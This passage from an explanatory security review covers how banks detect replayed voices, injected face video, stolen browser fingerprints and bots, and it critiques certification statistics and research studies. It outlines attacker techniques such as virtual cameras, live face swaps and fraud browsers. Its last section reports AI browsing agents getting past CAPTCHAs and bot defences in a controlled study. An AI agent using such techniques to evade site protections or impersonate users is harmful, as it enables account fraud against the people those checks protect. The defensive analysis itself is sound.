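Telephone calls add another difficulty because many connections sample sound 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4 kHz, including the frequencies where He and colleagues saw the clearest differences between loudspeakers. The 2021 contest included synthetic speech sent over real telephone connections, and detectors did worse on connections that carried fewer high frequencies. However, its replays of real speech were all played through loudspeakers in rooms, so it didn't test stolen recordings sent directly over a telephone connection.

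Physical checks have the same gap. *BlowLive* assumes that nobody has tampered with the phone's microphone. If malware recorded everything the microphone picked up during one of Ana's logins, the file would contain both the shifted tone and the sound of her breath, and an attacker could inject it later. Varying the tone at random might help, since an old file would then contain the wrong tone. *VoxAnchor* (2026) compares speech with throat vibrations measured by radar, which can expose injected audio if the radar signal is live. But its threat model excludes attackers who replace both signals with a matching pair, which it describes as a general limitation of systems that compare several sensors.

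## Laboratory and certification tests with recorded faces

Ana's bank may ask for a selfie or a short video of her face before it opens an account or sends a large payment. Faces are even harder to keep private than voices, so the check can't rely on secrecy. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, repeats a maxim from 2001 that liveness matters, not secrecy. If the system can tell that a living person is in front of the camera, a stolen picture of Ana should be useless. Liveness checks work much better against a picture held up to the camera than against a file injected in place of the camera's output.

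### What a picture of a face lacks

Passive liveness detection examines an image or video the user has already taken, while active detection requires the user to act in real time, such as by blinking or turning their head. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to describe products on the market.

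Passive software can look for traces of the object an attacker holds up. A screen's grid of pixels interferes with the camera's grid, which produces a moiré pattern. For example, if 100 screen pixels fall across 101 camera pixels, the picture gains a faint light and dark band about 100 pixels wide. Glass and glossy paper also reflect lamps and windows differently from skin.

Flatness is another clue. Suppose Ana's nose is 40 cm from her phone and her ears are 50 cm away. If she moves the phone slightly to one side, her nose shifts 25% further across the picture than her ears. If the phone is filming a flat photograph of her instead, both shift by the same amount.

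Other software checks for signs of life, such as a pulse. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, which people can't see but a good camera can measure. A printed photo shows no pulse, but a video of Ana on a phone screen may still show a weak one, depending on how much of the signal the compression and the second camera have removed.

An injected video of the real Ana passes all these checks, because nobody filmed a screen and the original camera captured her depth, her blinking and perhaps her pulse. Carta (2025) writes in *Injection attack* that this appeals to attackers because the best liveness systems easily detect screens, while an injected video stream needs no screen and loses little or no image quality. Carta directs a testing laboratory and edited the European specification on injection, CEN/TS 18099.

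### Testing the camera instead of the picture

Attackers often inject video through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, describe a detector that tests the camera instead of analysing the picture.

While the user is on the login page, a script requests eight picture heights and six frame rates from the camera. Some are absurd, such as heights of 11 and 10,001 pixels. For each request, the script records what the browser reports, how the picture actually changes and how long the change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware. A virtual camera makes the change in software, which is often faster, and may report a change it hasn't made.

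The researchers compare two sessions on the same operating system and browser, one with a real camera and one with a virtual camera. For four of the six requests shown, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one. The real camera delivered a picture 1,001 pixels high when that height was requested, but the virtual one never exceeded 360 pixels. Such differences vary between devices, so no single measurement is reliable, and the researchers trained models to combine the measurements. Their data came from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and they kept a fifth of it for the final test.

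| Share of attacks missed | Share of genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The last row can't be precise, because a fifth of the attacks is about 562, and 0.1% of 562 is roughly half an attack. Even with the results in the first row, a bank would find it hard to justify refusing a login. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, the detector would catch 90 of them and flag about 1,445 genuine users. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues nevertheless describe the false positive rate as low. Their figures better support their recommendation to use the detector as one layer among several. They also report that a larger dataset noticeably improved the results.

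The data may also make the task look easier than it is. Attacks made up 96% of the Linux sessions but under 5% of the Android ones, so a model could have gained accuracy by learning how cameras on desktop computers behave. The researchers labelled the sessions using the video and its accompanying data, but the camera's name revealed the software in only about a quarter of the attacks. They might have labelled an injected video as genuine if it looked normal and came from a camera with a normal name.

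An attacker who controls the device can change most of what the detector measures. In most of the attacks, the camera's name was already missing or disguised. The answers to the script's requests also pass through the attacker's browser, which the attacker could modify to return the answers of a real camera. The attacker could even collect those answers from an honest user and replay them along with the video. Choosing the requested sizes at random would make this replay harder.

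Kurmankhojayev and colleagues accept that such manipulation is possible in theory but think the effort would probably exceed the benefit. That may be true for someone attacking a single account, but it is less convincing for a criminal who can do the work once and sell the result. The detector also doesn't cover attacks that leave the real camera in place and replace its pictures after capture, because the camera still passes every test.

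### Asking for a movement

A bank can instead ask Ana to turn her head, smile or cover one eye, in a random order. A recording of last week's login will contain the wrong movements. Many users are already familiar with such requests. In July 2026, Google introduced account recovery using a video of guided head movements, according to ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards*.

As with spoken numbers, an attacker could splice together one clip of each gesture, though the joins might show. Software that replaces the attacker's face with Ana's in live video leaves no joins, because the attacker performs each requested movement in front of a real camera. This is no longer a replay, since the movement is live and the face is synthetic. Some of these programs need only a photo of the person being impersonated.

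In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested whether the movements at least make the fake face easier to detect. Six volunteers each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 attacks, for a total of 108 sessions. The attacks used two live face-swapping programs and the faces of 24 other people. In every session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions, while a detector checked for visual flaws. The researchers had not trained the detector on either program.

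The detector's accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when averaged over the movements. Moving evidently helped, partly because the active period gave the detector more to average, and perhaps also because the attack software has trouble with unusual angles and with objects in front of the face.

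Head movements had among the highest scores, but with only six people, the advantage over holding still could be chance. Smiles and other expressions showed no clear benefit. Covering part of the face made one of the programs harder to detect, reducing the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. A plausible explanation is that this program had a feature for keeping hands visible in front of the swapped face, but the researchers didn't repeat the test without it. A bank that chose this gesture because it exposed older software could therefore make its check worse.

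Attackers also took a median of one second longer to complete the actions. Part of the delay came from the software, so a faster computer or a better program might remove that part. Timing alone gave an AUC of 0.732, which is too low to use without other evidence.

The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the sample is so small that one more rejected genuine session would have raised the false positive rate from 11.1% to 13.9%. The results also exclude sessions that ran out of time. Firc and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and note that attacks in earlier work had defeated commercial checks that tested only whether the user moved correctly.

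### Asking for a reflection

A phone can also issue a challenge that requires no action from Ana. Its screen flashes a random sequence of colours, and software looks for the same sequence in the light reflected from her face. Eight flashes, each in one of four colours, allow 65,536 sequences, so an old recording would match a new sequence once in that many attempts on average, provided the software reads every flash correctly.

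It often can't do so outdoors, where sunlight overwhelms the screen's light. If the software allows up to two wrong colours, 277 sequences count as correct for a given recording, and its chance of passing rises to about 1 in 237. That still protects well against one old video, but not against hundreds of attempts.

Live animation is harder to stop. The attacker's software can read the colours on the screen and tint the false face to match. The bank then has to look for subtler errors, such as a cheek that reflects as much light as the nose or a tint that arrives too late. How often a detector finds such errors has to be measured, and the strongest published results don't isolate the effect of the light. According to a report carried by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, the laboratory Ingenium tested iProov's product, which uses signals called Flashmark to confirm that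 the user is present. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the product blocked every injection during 40 days of testing and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Those figures describe all the product's defences together, including any that detect a tampered device.

### What the standards measure

A certificate is a different kind of evidence from a research paper. A laboratory tests one version of one product against a stated set of attacks and confirms the result, usually in a short letter. The vendor normally pays for the test and decides whether to publish the letter, so failures seldom become public.

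ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, uses two main measures. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. They correspond to the false negative rate and the false positive rate, respectively.

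The standard requires a separate APCER for each type of attack, because an overall average can hide a weakness. Suppose a system accepts none of 150 printed photos and 15 of 150 masks. Its overall error is 5%, but it accepts 10% of masks, and attackers will use masks. The standard prescribes how to test and report, but buyers and certification schemes decide which error rates are acceptable.

Neither APCER nor BPCER means much alone, since a system that rejected everybody would have an APCER of 0%. iBeta's *Idemia PAD Level 2 Passive Confirmation Letter* (2020) reports an APCER of 0% for Idemia's Web Capture software but refers readers to the final report for the BPCER. A bank using such letters to choose a product should ask for both rates.

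The main document for injection is CEN/TS 18099. It distinguishes the method, which is how the attacker gets into the data stream, from the instrument, which is the picture or video the attacker sends. Carta's examples of methods include virtual cameras, emulated phones and altered app functions. Instruments range from stolen recordings, which may be unedited, to face swaps and wholly artificial faces. In the resulting test, as iProov (2026) describes it, evaluators first try to establish a method and, if they succeed, see which instruments get through. Testing both is informative because a product may block the method but be unable to recognise a replayed video, or may recognise that video but leave the data stream open to a better one.

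According to Carta, the specification has basic, substantial and high levels, which differ in the number of attacks and the days of testing. When evaluators find an attack that works, they reproduce it and rate its difficulty. *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists the rating factors, such as the time, expertise and equipment needed, and how easily the attacker can obtain the victim's biometric data. It also requires tests with legitimate users but leaves out cryptographic mechanisms. A certificate under it therefore gives no assurance about the keys that a phone might use to sign its pictures.

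Regulators have started to rely on these tests. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, require defences against both presentation attacks and injected or forged media when services verify people remotely for US federal agencies. iProov notes that the guidelines also refer to CEN/TS 18099, though this is weaker than requiring a certificate. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that qualified trust service providers in the European Union, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services, have until the end of 2026 to complete biometric tests that cover both kinds of attack.

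### Zero successful attacks

Many published certificates report no successful attacks. Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, counted eight companies whose injection detection had passed an independent laboratory's assessment by September. Idemia followed in October, announcing that its WebCapture software had passed independent tests (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026). Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that the software stopped every attack by BixeLab, an Australian laboratory.

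BixeLab qualifies such results in its letters. In a letter on the identity-check vendor Advance.AI, quoted in Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*, BixeLab reports no successful bypass "within the scope of executed testing". It describes the test as closely aligned with CEN/TS 18099 but not accredited, because the US accreditation programme for laboratories did not yet cover injection testing.

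A count of zero can also be due to chance. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate consistent with zero successes at 95% confidence is the p that makes this probability 5%. For small p, it is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. With 600 attempts, for example, the limit is about 0.5%, since 0.995^600 is about 4.9%.

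ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that BixeLab made 600 injection attempts against software from the vendor Aware, using ten types of instrument and four methods, and that none succeeded. BixeLab made 48 attempts in a test of FaceTec's software. In 2020, iBeta tested Idemia's software against five types of presentation attack, trying each type 150 times. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* reports a test with 100 presentation attacks of a more difficult kind.

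| Test | Attempts, none successful | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| BixeLab on FaceTec | 48 injections | 6.3% |
| BixeLab on Oz Forensics | 100 presentations | 3% |
| iBeta on Idemia | 150 presentations of each type | 2% for each type |
| BixeLab on Aware | 600 injections | 0.5% |

All four products scored zero, but the evidence for Aware's score is more than ten times as strong as the evidence for FaceTec's. The Oz Forensics test used four types of attack. If the attempts were split equally, each type had 25, and the upper limit on the success rate of any one type is about 12%.

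These limits are also too low if the attempts aren't independent. Ten instruments and four methods make 40 combinations, so 600 attempts would allow 15 repeats of each. If the software always responds the same way to the same file sent by the same route, the repeats add almost no information. The test then has an effective sample size of 40 and a limit of 7.5%.

### Blind tests and government tests

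Errors are more common when someone other than the vendor chooses the laboratory and the attacks. *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the Center for Identification Technology Research, a university-based centre that Schuckers directs, organised the 2026 LivDet-Face competition with two universities. The organisers kept the test data secret, so nobody could train on it. According to Mitek, which took the top three places for still images, eleven teams entered and the ten types of attack included screen replays.

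According to Incode, the winning vendor, the best video detector had an average error of 4.74% and the runner-up 8.94%. This figure is the mean of the APCER (the share of attacks accepted) and the BPCER (the share of genuine users rejected), so 4.74% could mean that the detector made both errors equally often, or that it accepted 9.48% of attacks and rejected no genuine users. The hardest attacks to detect were high-quality masks rather than replays, which is consistent with Carta's view that good systems easily detect screens.

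The US Department of Homeland Security has run several rounds of tests on remote identity checks. In an early round, according to Biometric Update, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate for attacks using screens and printouts was 2%, but one system missed 88% of these attacks. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that Idemia's system was among those with a perfect record.

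The next round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, assessed six active and twelve passive systems. According to Biometric Update, it was a joint project with other federal agencies, including the Transportation Security Administration. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, from Paravision, accepted few enough attacks to meet the required threshold. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the threshold. Idemia's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, while another accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of users.

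Idemia's products had no failures in iBeta's test or the first government round, a 3.3% failure rate in the second government round, and no failures in BixeLab's injection test. The software may have changed between tests, and the attacks differed. But a bank that had read only the certificates would have expected a failure rate closer to zero than 3.3%.

Government tests also show how much results depend on ordinary conditions. Howard and colleagues, from the department and the contractor SAIC, photographed 634 paid volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The test included no attacks, so every rejection was a mistake. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users, and the benchmark was a rejection rate below 3% on all three phones.

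Seven of the nine systems met the benchmark in office light with a member of staff guiding the volunteer. Four met it when an app took the picture automatically, and only one met it in dim light. One system rejected nobody in the office but rejected 66% of people on one phone in dim light. A laboratory that tests genuine users only in good light would miss this. A bank using such a system would probably respond to customers' complaints by lowering the threshold, which would let in more attacks than the certificate suggests.

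The department is changing the tests as attacks change. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, describes their extension to synthetic media. Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, adds that the second rally will use harder data and that the third should publish results under the vendors' names. The first rally anonymised its results, so the public could match a system to its vendor only if the vendor disclosed it.

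### A fixed list and an adaptive attacker

The 3/n limit applies to future attacks that resemble those in the test, but an attacker has no reason to choose such attacks. For a method that wasn't on the laboratory's list, n is zero and the calculation gives no limit. An attacker can also fail privately many times, learn from each rejection, and then attack thousands of accounts with the one method that works. The success rate in those accounts could be close to 100%, even though the laboratory's result was correct.

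Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing* reports that when SocialProof Security tested Incode's product, injection succeeded repeatedly against the version that runs in a web browser. Incode fixed the problems, and the product passed the retest without a bypass, although this mainly shows that the known holes are closed. Incode concluded that phone apps offer stronger protection, because phones restrict what other software can do to the camera.

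CEN/TS 18099 deals with part of this problem by giving evaluators time to search for weaknesses and by rating how difficult each successful attack was. More days of testing are therefore more reassuring than more repeats of the same file. But both the product and the attackers' software continue to change after even a long search ends.

A seemingly comprehensive list of tested attacks could also omit replay. Carta includes unedited stolen recordings among the instruments that an injection test can use. The published description of BixeLab's test of Advance.AI lists morphed images, deepfakes, animated faces and 3D avatars, all altered or synthetic. A detector could catch every one by finding signs of manipulation and still accept an untouched video of Ana. A bank that wants protection against replay should therefore ask the laboratory whether it injected genuine recordings, how many different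 ones it used, and whether the product had processed any of them before.

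## Field measurements of stolen browser fingerprints

A company's login records contain the attacks that criminals actually use, but the company has to work out afterwards which logins were attacks. Laboratory staff already know, because they made the attacks themselves. Researchers have used login records to study browser fingerprints on a large scale. Criminals steal these fingerprints along with passwords and have sold them in bulk on sites such as Genesis Market.

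### What a fingerprint contains and how a login uses it

*Gummy Browsers* (Liu, Shrestha and Saxena, 2021) divides the attributes of a browser fingerprint into three groups. One group contains attributes that the browser supplies when a script queries it, such as the language, time zone, screen resolution, graphics hardware, battery level and user-agent (a line of text that gives the browser's name and version and the operating system).

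The script infers other attributes by giving the browser a task. It may time a calculation, or it may have the browser draw text and shapes and then examine the result, which varies with the operating system, fonts and graphics driver. The last group consists of plugins and extensions. A script can detect an ad blocker, for instance, by loading a fake advertisement and checking whether it appears.

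After a successful login, a bank can store the browser's fingerprint with the customer's account. If the next login comes from a browser that matches closely, some systems accept the password alone and skip the second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This is convenient for the customer, but a thief who has the password and a copy of the fingerprint may not need the phone.

Banks usually combine the fingerprint with other signals in a risk score. Suppose Ana's bank adds 40 points for an unknown browser, 30 for a network address outside her usual area and 30 if the browser lacks the cookie (a small stored identifier) from her last visit. The bank asks for a code if the score reaches 50. A stranger who has only her password scores 100. Copying her fingerprint reduces the score to 60, which still triggers the code. If the stranger also connects through an address in her city,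 the score falls to 30 and the bank doesn't ask for a code.

### One capture from the victim

Browser fingerprints change as people update their browsers, so a matching algorithm has to tolerate some differences. Liu and colleagues tested two published algorithms for tracking browsers over time. Panopticlick compares eight attributes, including fonts, plugins, time zone and screen resolution, and can accept a changed value if it is similar enough to the old one. FP-Stalker uses more attributes and comes in two versions, one with fixed rules and one that adds a random forest to score how similar two fingerprints are.

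The victim visits a website that the attacker controls, which collects the same attributes as any other fingerprinting site. The attacker then makes another browser report those values. Using data from more than 200 users, Liu and colleagues found that after one capture, fingerprinting algorithms mistook the attacker for the victim at rates above 0.9 in every case, and kept doing so for a long time. The algorithms also still recognised the victim at rates above 0.9 in most cases, so neither the victim nor the website would have noticed anything wrong.

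The experiment assumed a website without cookies and defeated only the fingerprint check, not the password. A bank that also checked for a cookie from Ana's laptop would have more evidence, but malware can steal cookies too unless the bank binds the session to her device.

One of FP-Stalker's rules could help detect old copies. It rules out a match if the new fingerprint has an older browser version than the one on file. A stolen copy would fail this check if Ana had updated her browser since the theft. An attacker can edit the version number, but it may then be inconsistent with the rest of the fingerprint.

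### Comparing the reported browser with the real one

*Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for this kind of disagreement, built with a large financial company that the paper calls FinOrg. The detector tests whether a visitor's browser behaves like the one named in its user-agent. Someone impersonating Ana will at least copy her user-agent, but may be using a different browser or version.

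The test relies on JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages. Every browser provides JavaScript with built-in objects, such as the one that represents an element of a page, and each object has a set of properties. New browser versions add and remove properties, so the number of properties roughly indicates the version. Browser Polygraph counts the properties of 22 objects and checks whether six particular properties exist, for a total of 28 features.

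The researchers started with 513 candidate features and dropped those that no longer distinguished current browsers or that honest users' settings could change. Extensions can also change these features. For example, one popular privacy extension adds two properties to the page-element object, so an honest customer who installs it no longer has the expected number of properties.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the sessions into 11 groups by their features, without using the user-agents. One group contained Chrome and Edge 110 to 113, for example, and another contained Firefox 101 to 114. Browser Polygraph flags a session if its features put it in a different group from the one its user-agent belongs to, and calculates a risk factor. This is the gap between the reported version and the closest version from the same maker in the group chosen by features, divided by four and rounded down.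 If that group has no browser from the same maker, the risk factor is 20.

Suppose a session reports Chrome 112, but its features put it in the group with Chrome 90 to 101. The closest version in that group, 101, is 11 versions away, so the risk factor is 2. If the features matched the group with Chrome 59 to 68, the gap would be 44 versions and the risk factor 11. If they matched Firefox 101 to 114, the risk factor would be 20.

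FinOrg required an answer within 100 milliseconds and less than one kilobyte of data per user, because the system had to handle heavy traffic. FingerprintJS, a widely used fingerprinting tool, took 51 milliseconds in the researchers' tests but needed about 23 kilobytes. AmIUnique, an academic tool, took about 1.5 seconds and needed 60 kilobytes. Browser Polygraph took 6 milliseconds and needed one kilobyte.

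It met these limits by leaving out most of what makes a fingerprint distinctive. Only 0.3% of its fingerprints were unique, compared with about 81% of the much fuller ones that Andriamilanto and colleagues collected. This is good for privacy, but the tool can tell only whether the browser appears to be the one named in the user-agent, not whether the visitor is Ana.

### Eighteen of about 880 takeovers

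The main evaluation covered about 205,000 sessions of logged-in users on one of FinOrg's secondary purchase portals, from March to mid-July 2023. Browser Polygraph flagged 897 of them. FinOrg supplied tags showing which sessions came from an unfamiliar network address, which had a new cookie, and which it linked to an account takeover within 72 hours.

| Sessions | Unfamiliar address | New cookie | Account takeover |
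|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 49% | 0.43% |
| Random sample of 897 | 48% | 53% | 0.22% |
| All 897 flagged | 78% | 75% | 2% |
| Flagged, risk factor above 4 | 94% | 85% | 5.83% |

The overall rate of 0.43% implies about 880 takeovers among the 205,000 sessions. Two percent of 897 is about 18, so Browser Polygraph flagged about 18 takeovers, or 2% of the total, and missed about 860.

A random sample of 897 sessions would have included about four takeovers on average, so the flag does help identify them. False positives were also rare, at about 879 of the roughly 204,000 sessions without a takeover (0.43%).

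The 2% in Kalantari and colleagues' table is the share of flagged sessions that led to a takeover, although they call it a "lower-than-expected detection rate". The share of takeovers that the tool flagged is a different quantity, which happens to be about 2% as well. A company deciding whether to use such a tool needs the first figure to estimate how many customers it would inconvenience for each thief it stopped, and the second to estimate how many thieves would get through.

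As with Sadeghpour's classifier for replayed mouse movements, a flag could justify asking for a second proof of identity but not locking the account. About 49 out of 50 flagged sessions had no link to a takeover, and even among those with a risk factor above 4, about 16 out of 17 had none. This higher-risk group was also small, with at most about 300 sessions if it contained no more than the 18 takeovers found among all the flagged sessions.

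The 897 flagged sessions came from the data the researchers used to train the clustering model. The training didn't use the takeover tags, so the model can't have memorised them, but the researchers didn't test it on later attacks. They used data from late July to October 2023 only to check whether new browser versions fell into the expected groups.

They did so for about three and a half months, until Firefox 119 changed the page-element object. Nearly 99% of Firefox 119 sessions then fell into a group that had contained only Chrome and Edge. The formula above would have given almost every customer who installed the update the maximum risk factor of 20. Because browser updates can cause such errors, a consistency check needs constant maintenance. The tool's monitoring detected this change and signalled that the model needed retraining.

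### Why a complete copy passes

Kalantari and colleagues also tested the tool on fraud browsers. These are modified browsers, often sold as privacy software, that let a user load someone else's stolen profile. They created 53 profiles in four such products and visited their own test site with each. Browser Polygraph flagged 41 profiles (77%), and the rate for individual products ranged from 67% to 84%.

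The tool did far better here than at FinOrg because of the kind of software it tested. The researchers sort fraud browsers into four categories.

| Category | How the software imitates the victim's browser | Can Browser Polygraph detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its fingerprint matches no legitimate browser | Yes |
| 2 | It has the fingerprint of a real browser, which stays the same when the user-agent changes | Usually |
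| 3 | It switches to a matching browser engine when the user-agent changes | No |
| 4 | It is an ordinary browser, running in an environment set up to resemble the victim's | No |

All four products in the test belonged to category 2. The tool missed a profile when the reported version and the real one fell into the same group, such as Chrome 63 and Chrome 61.

The tool cannot detect categories 3 and 4 because it only checks for mismatches. If the user-agent says Chrome 112 and the software really is Chrome 112, every value the tool measures is correct. The same would be true if a script replayed a complete recording from Ana's laptop, including the property counts. Kalantari and colleagues accept that fingerprint replay could defeat their tool in theory, although the published attack they discuss did not copy those counts.

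Combining the two sets of results gives a rough estimate. If Browser Polygraph detects 77% of category 2 browsers, the 18 takeovers it flagged at FinOrg suggest that about 23 involved such browsers, less than 3% of the total. The other thieves may have used ordinary browsers or better fraud browsers, or FinOrg may have tagged some sessions wrongly. Nine of the ten fraud browsers the researchers examined belonged to categories 1 and 2, so the range of products on sale is evidently a poor guide to which ones successful thieves use.

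### Contradictions within and between requests

Browser Polygraph compares every other attribute with the user-agent, but any two attributes can contradict each other. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for such contradictions in known bot traffic. They bought visits from 20 services that advertise realistic website traffic and gave each service its own secret web address, so they knew which service had sent each request. They recorded 507,080 requests between September and November 2023.

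Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, missed 44.56% and 52.93% of these requests, respectively. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures.) Many of the missed requests contained combinations that shouldn't exist. For example, real iPhones came in 12 screen resolutions, but the supposed iPhones in the data had 83. For one service that sold European traffic, 99.83% of requests came from network addresses that matched Europe, but only 56% of the browsers reported a matching time zone.

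Other contradictions appeared only when the researchers compared several requests. They gave each visiting browser a cookie containing a large random number, so requests with the same cookie should have come from the same device. The device with the most requests reported many different processor types, although a real machine's processor type can't change.

The researchers turned these findings into rules, which reduced the share of requests that got past DataDome by 48% and past BotD by 45%. Nearly all of the improvement came from rules that detect contradictions within a single request. Comparing requests over time raised DataDome's detection rate by only about one percentage point, and a bot can avoid comparisons that rely on cookies by deleting its cookies.

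The rules worked almost as well on the fifth of the requests that the researchers had set aside for testing, but those requests came from the same 20 services, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would work against a new service. The rules also wrongly flagged about 70 of 2,206 requests from students, a false positive rate of 3.16%. The researchers suspect that some students had been experimenting with software that changes the user-agent. Every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, also broke the rules. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. At that false positive rate, a bank with a million honest logins a day would require a CAPTCHA for about 32,000 of them.

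These bots were inflating visitor numbers to earn advertising money, and they mostly invented or altered their attributes, which can create contradictions. A complete replay has no such contradictions, so the useful checks compare the recording with something outside it, such as the network address of the new connection or the attributes the same account has sent since the theft.

### Hostile and ordinary fingerprints at 14 companies

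The largest of these studies, *Him of Many Faces* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), shows how often attackers' fingerprints match those of ordinary visitors. It analysed 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites, including banks, shops and airlines, from January to June 2021. The security company F5 used its own detection system to class 42.5% of the requests as bots or fraud.

The data contained about 1.67 billion different fingerprints. Of these, 90.3% appeared only in traffic that F5 considered benign, 8.1% appeared only in hostile traffic, and 1.6% appeared in both. Wu and colleagues conclude that hostile fingerprints differ significantly from benign ones.

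The 1.6% understates the overlap for defenders because it is a share of all fingerprints, most of which belong to honest visitors. Hostile traffic contained about 162 million distinct fingerprints, and about 27 million of them, or one in six, also appeared in benign traffic. At the banks, 0.5% of fingerprints appeared only in hostile traffic and 1.4% appeared in both kinds, so nearly three-quarters of the fingerprints in hostile traffic had also come from visitors classed as benign. At the other financial companies, the share was almost 90%.

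A shared fingerprint isn't necessarily stolen. Two people with the same model of laptop may have identical fingerprints, and an attacker using an ordinary browser may match thousands of honest customers by chance. But the figures show that a bank can't rely on attackers' fingerprints looking unusual.

Attackers chose methods that suited their goals. People copying prices from shops and airlines mostly used simple scripts that can't run JavaScript, which are easy to recognise because most of the fingerprint is missing. These scripts sent over 80% of all hostile requests but only 30% of those involving fraudulent transactions. Automated or modified browsers sent nearly 70% of the requests involving fraud. Wu and colleagues explain that one successful fraud is worth more than many failed attempts, so the attacker takes more care to look like a customer. An average over all bots is therefore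 a poor guide to account theft.

Another signal was the number of fingerprints per account. At one bank, ordinary accounts averaged 1.3 and compromised ones 7.2, partly because several criminals were using the same account. A bank could watch for a sudden increase, but a thief who replays Ana's own fingerprint adds no new one to her account.

### Who decides which sessions were attacks

F5's own detection system supplied the labels in that study, so its mistakes affect the results. If an attacker copied a customer's fingerprint and behaviour well enough to deceive the system, the session counted as benign, and the true overlap between hostile and benign fingerprints could be larger than reported. If the system wrongly flagged an honest customer, that customer's fingerprint could appear in both groups, inflating the reported overlap.

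Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to measure the system's accuracy. They cite an external review which found that the product reduced the costs of account takeover by 96%. This suggests that the system works well for F5's customers, but it doesn't measure how many requests the system mislabels.

FinOrg's takeover tags have a similar problem. They record that the company believed an account had been taken over, based on suspicious activity linked to the browser fingerprint. If FinOrg's system and Browser Polygraph reacted to some of the same oddities, some of their agreement would be automatic.

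Missing labels can distort both error rates. Suppose thieves take over 200 accounts but the bank notices only 120. A new detector flags 60 of the takeovers the bank noticed and 20 of those it didn't. The bank will conclude that the detector caught half of the attacks and raised 20 false alarms. In fact it caught 80 of 200, or 40%, and all 20 supposed false alarms were real takeovers.

Venugopalan and colleagues criticise both earlier studies for relying on a company's labels. Their secret web addresses solve this problem, but only for traffic they bought, and researchers can't buy a sample of successful bank thefts. Field data is therefore good evidence of which attacks are common, how they differ between industries and whether a flag raises the odds of fraud, but it can't show how many perfect replays succeeded unnoticed. A bank could estimate how many its own system misses by recording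 volunteers' logins and replaying them against the live system, since it would know which sessions were attacks.

### AI agents in ordinary browsers

All the field data above dates from 2021 to 2023, before people began to use AI agents to browse the web for them. These agents use a language model to decide what to click and type, and many control an ordinary browser on the user's own computer. The studies of these agents published in 2026 are controlled experiments rather than field measurements, but they show which of the signals above still work.

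Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. They trained a classifier to tell the agents from the students and from one another. Its F1 score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone. Most agents running on a local computer showed that computer's fingerprint, and three agents produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac.

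Even 0.82 may overstate how well agents can be told from people. The students used their own computers, so none of them shared a fingerprint with an agent. Wang and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. If someone installs an agent on their own laptop, it will probably have the same fingerprint as they do.

Behaviour distinguished the agents much better, with an F1 score of 0.999. Some pasted whole sentences, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. One cloud-based agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows and Linux shortcut, so its behaviour contradicted its fingerprint. But the classifier was trained and tested on the same agents doing the same tasks, and the agents had little reason to hide. An attacker could have an agent replay recorded human typing, and the bank would again need the defences against replayed input.

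In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit test sites protected by CAPTCHAs and other defences. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence with at least one of the language models tested. The researchers also examined the first message of each encrypted connection, which helps identify the software that sent it by listing the encryption methods the software supports. This check can expose a simple script that sends a stolen Chrome fingerprint, because the script's first message differs from Chrome's. It didn't distinguish people from agents that controlled Chrome on the researchers' laptops, because both produced the same messages.

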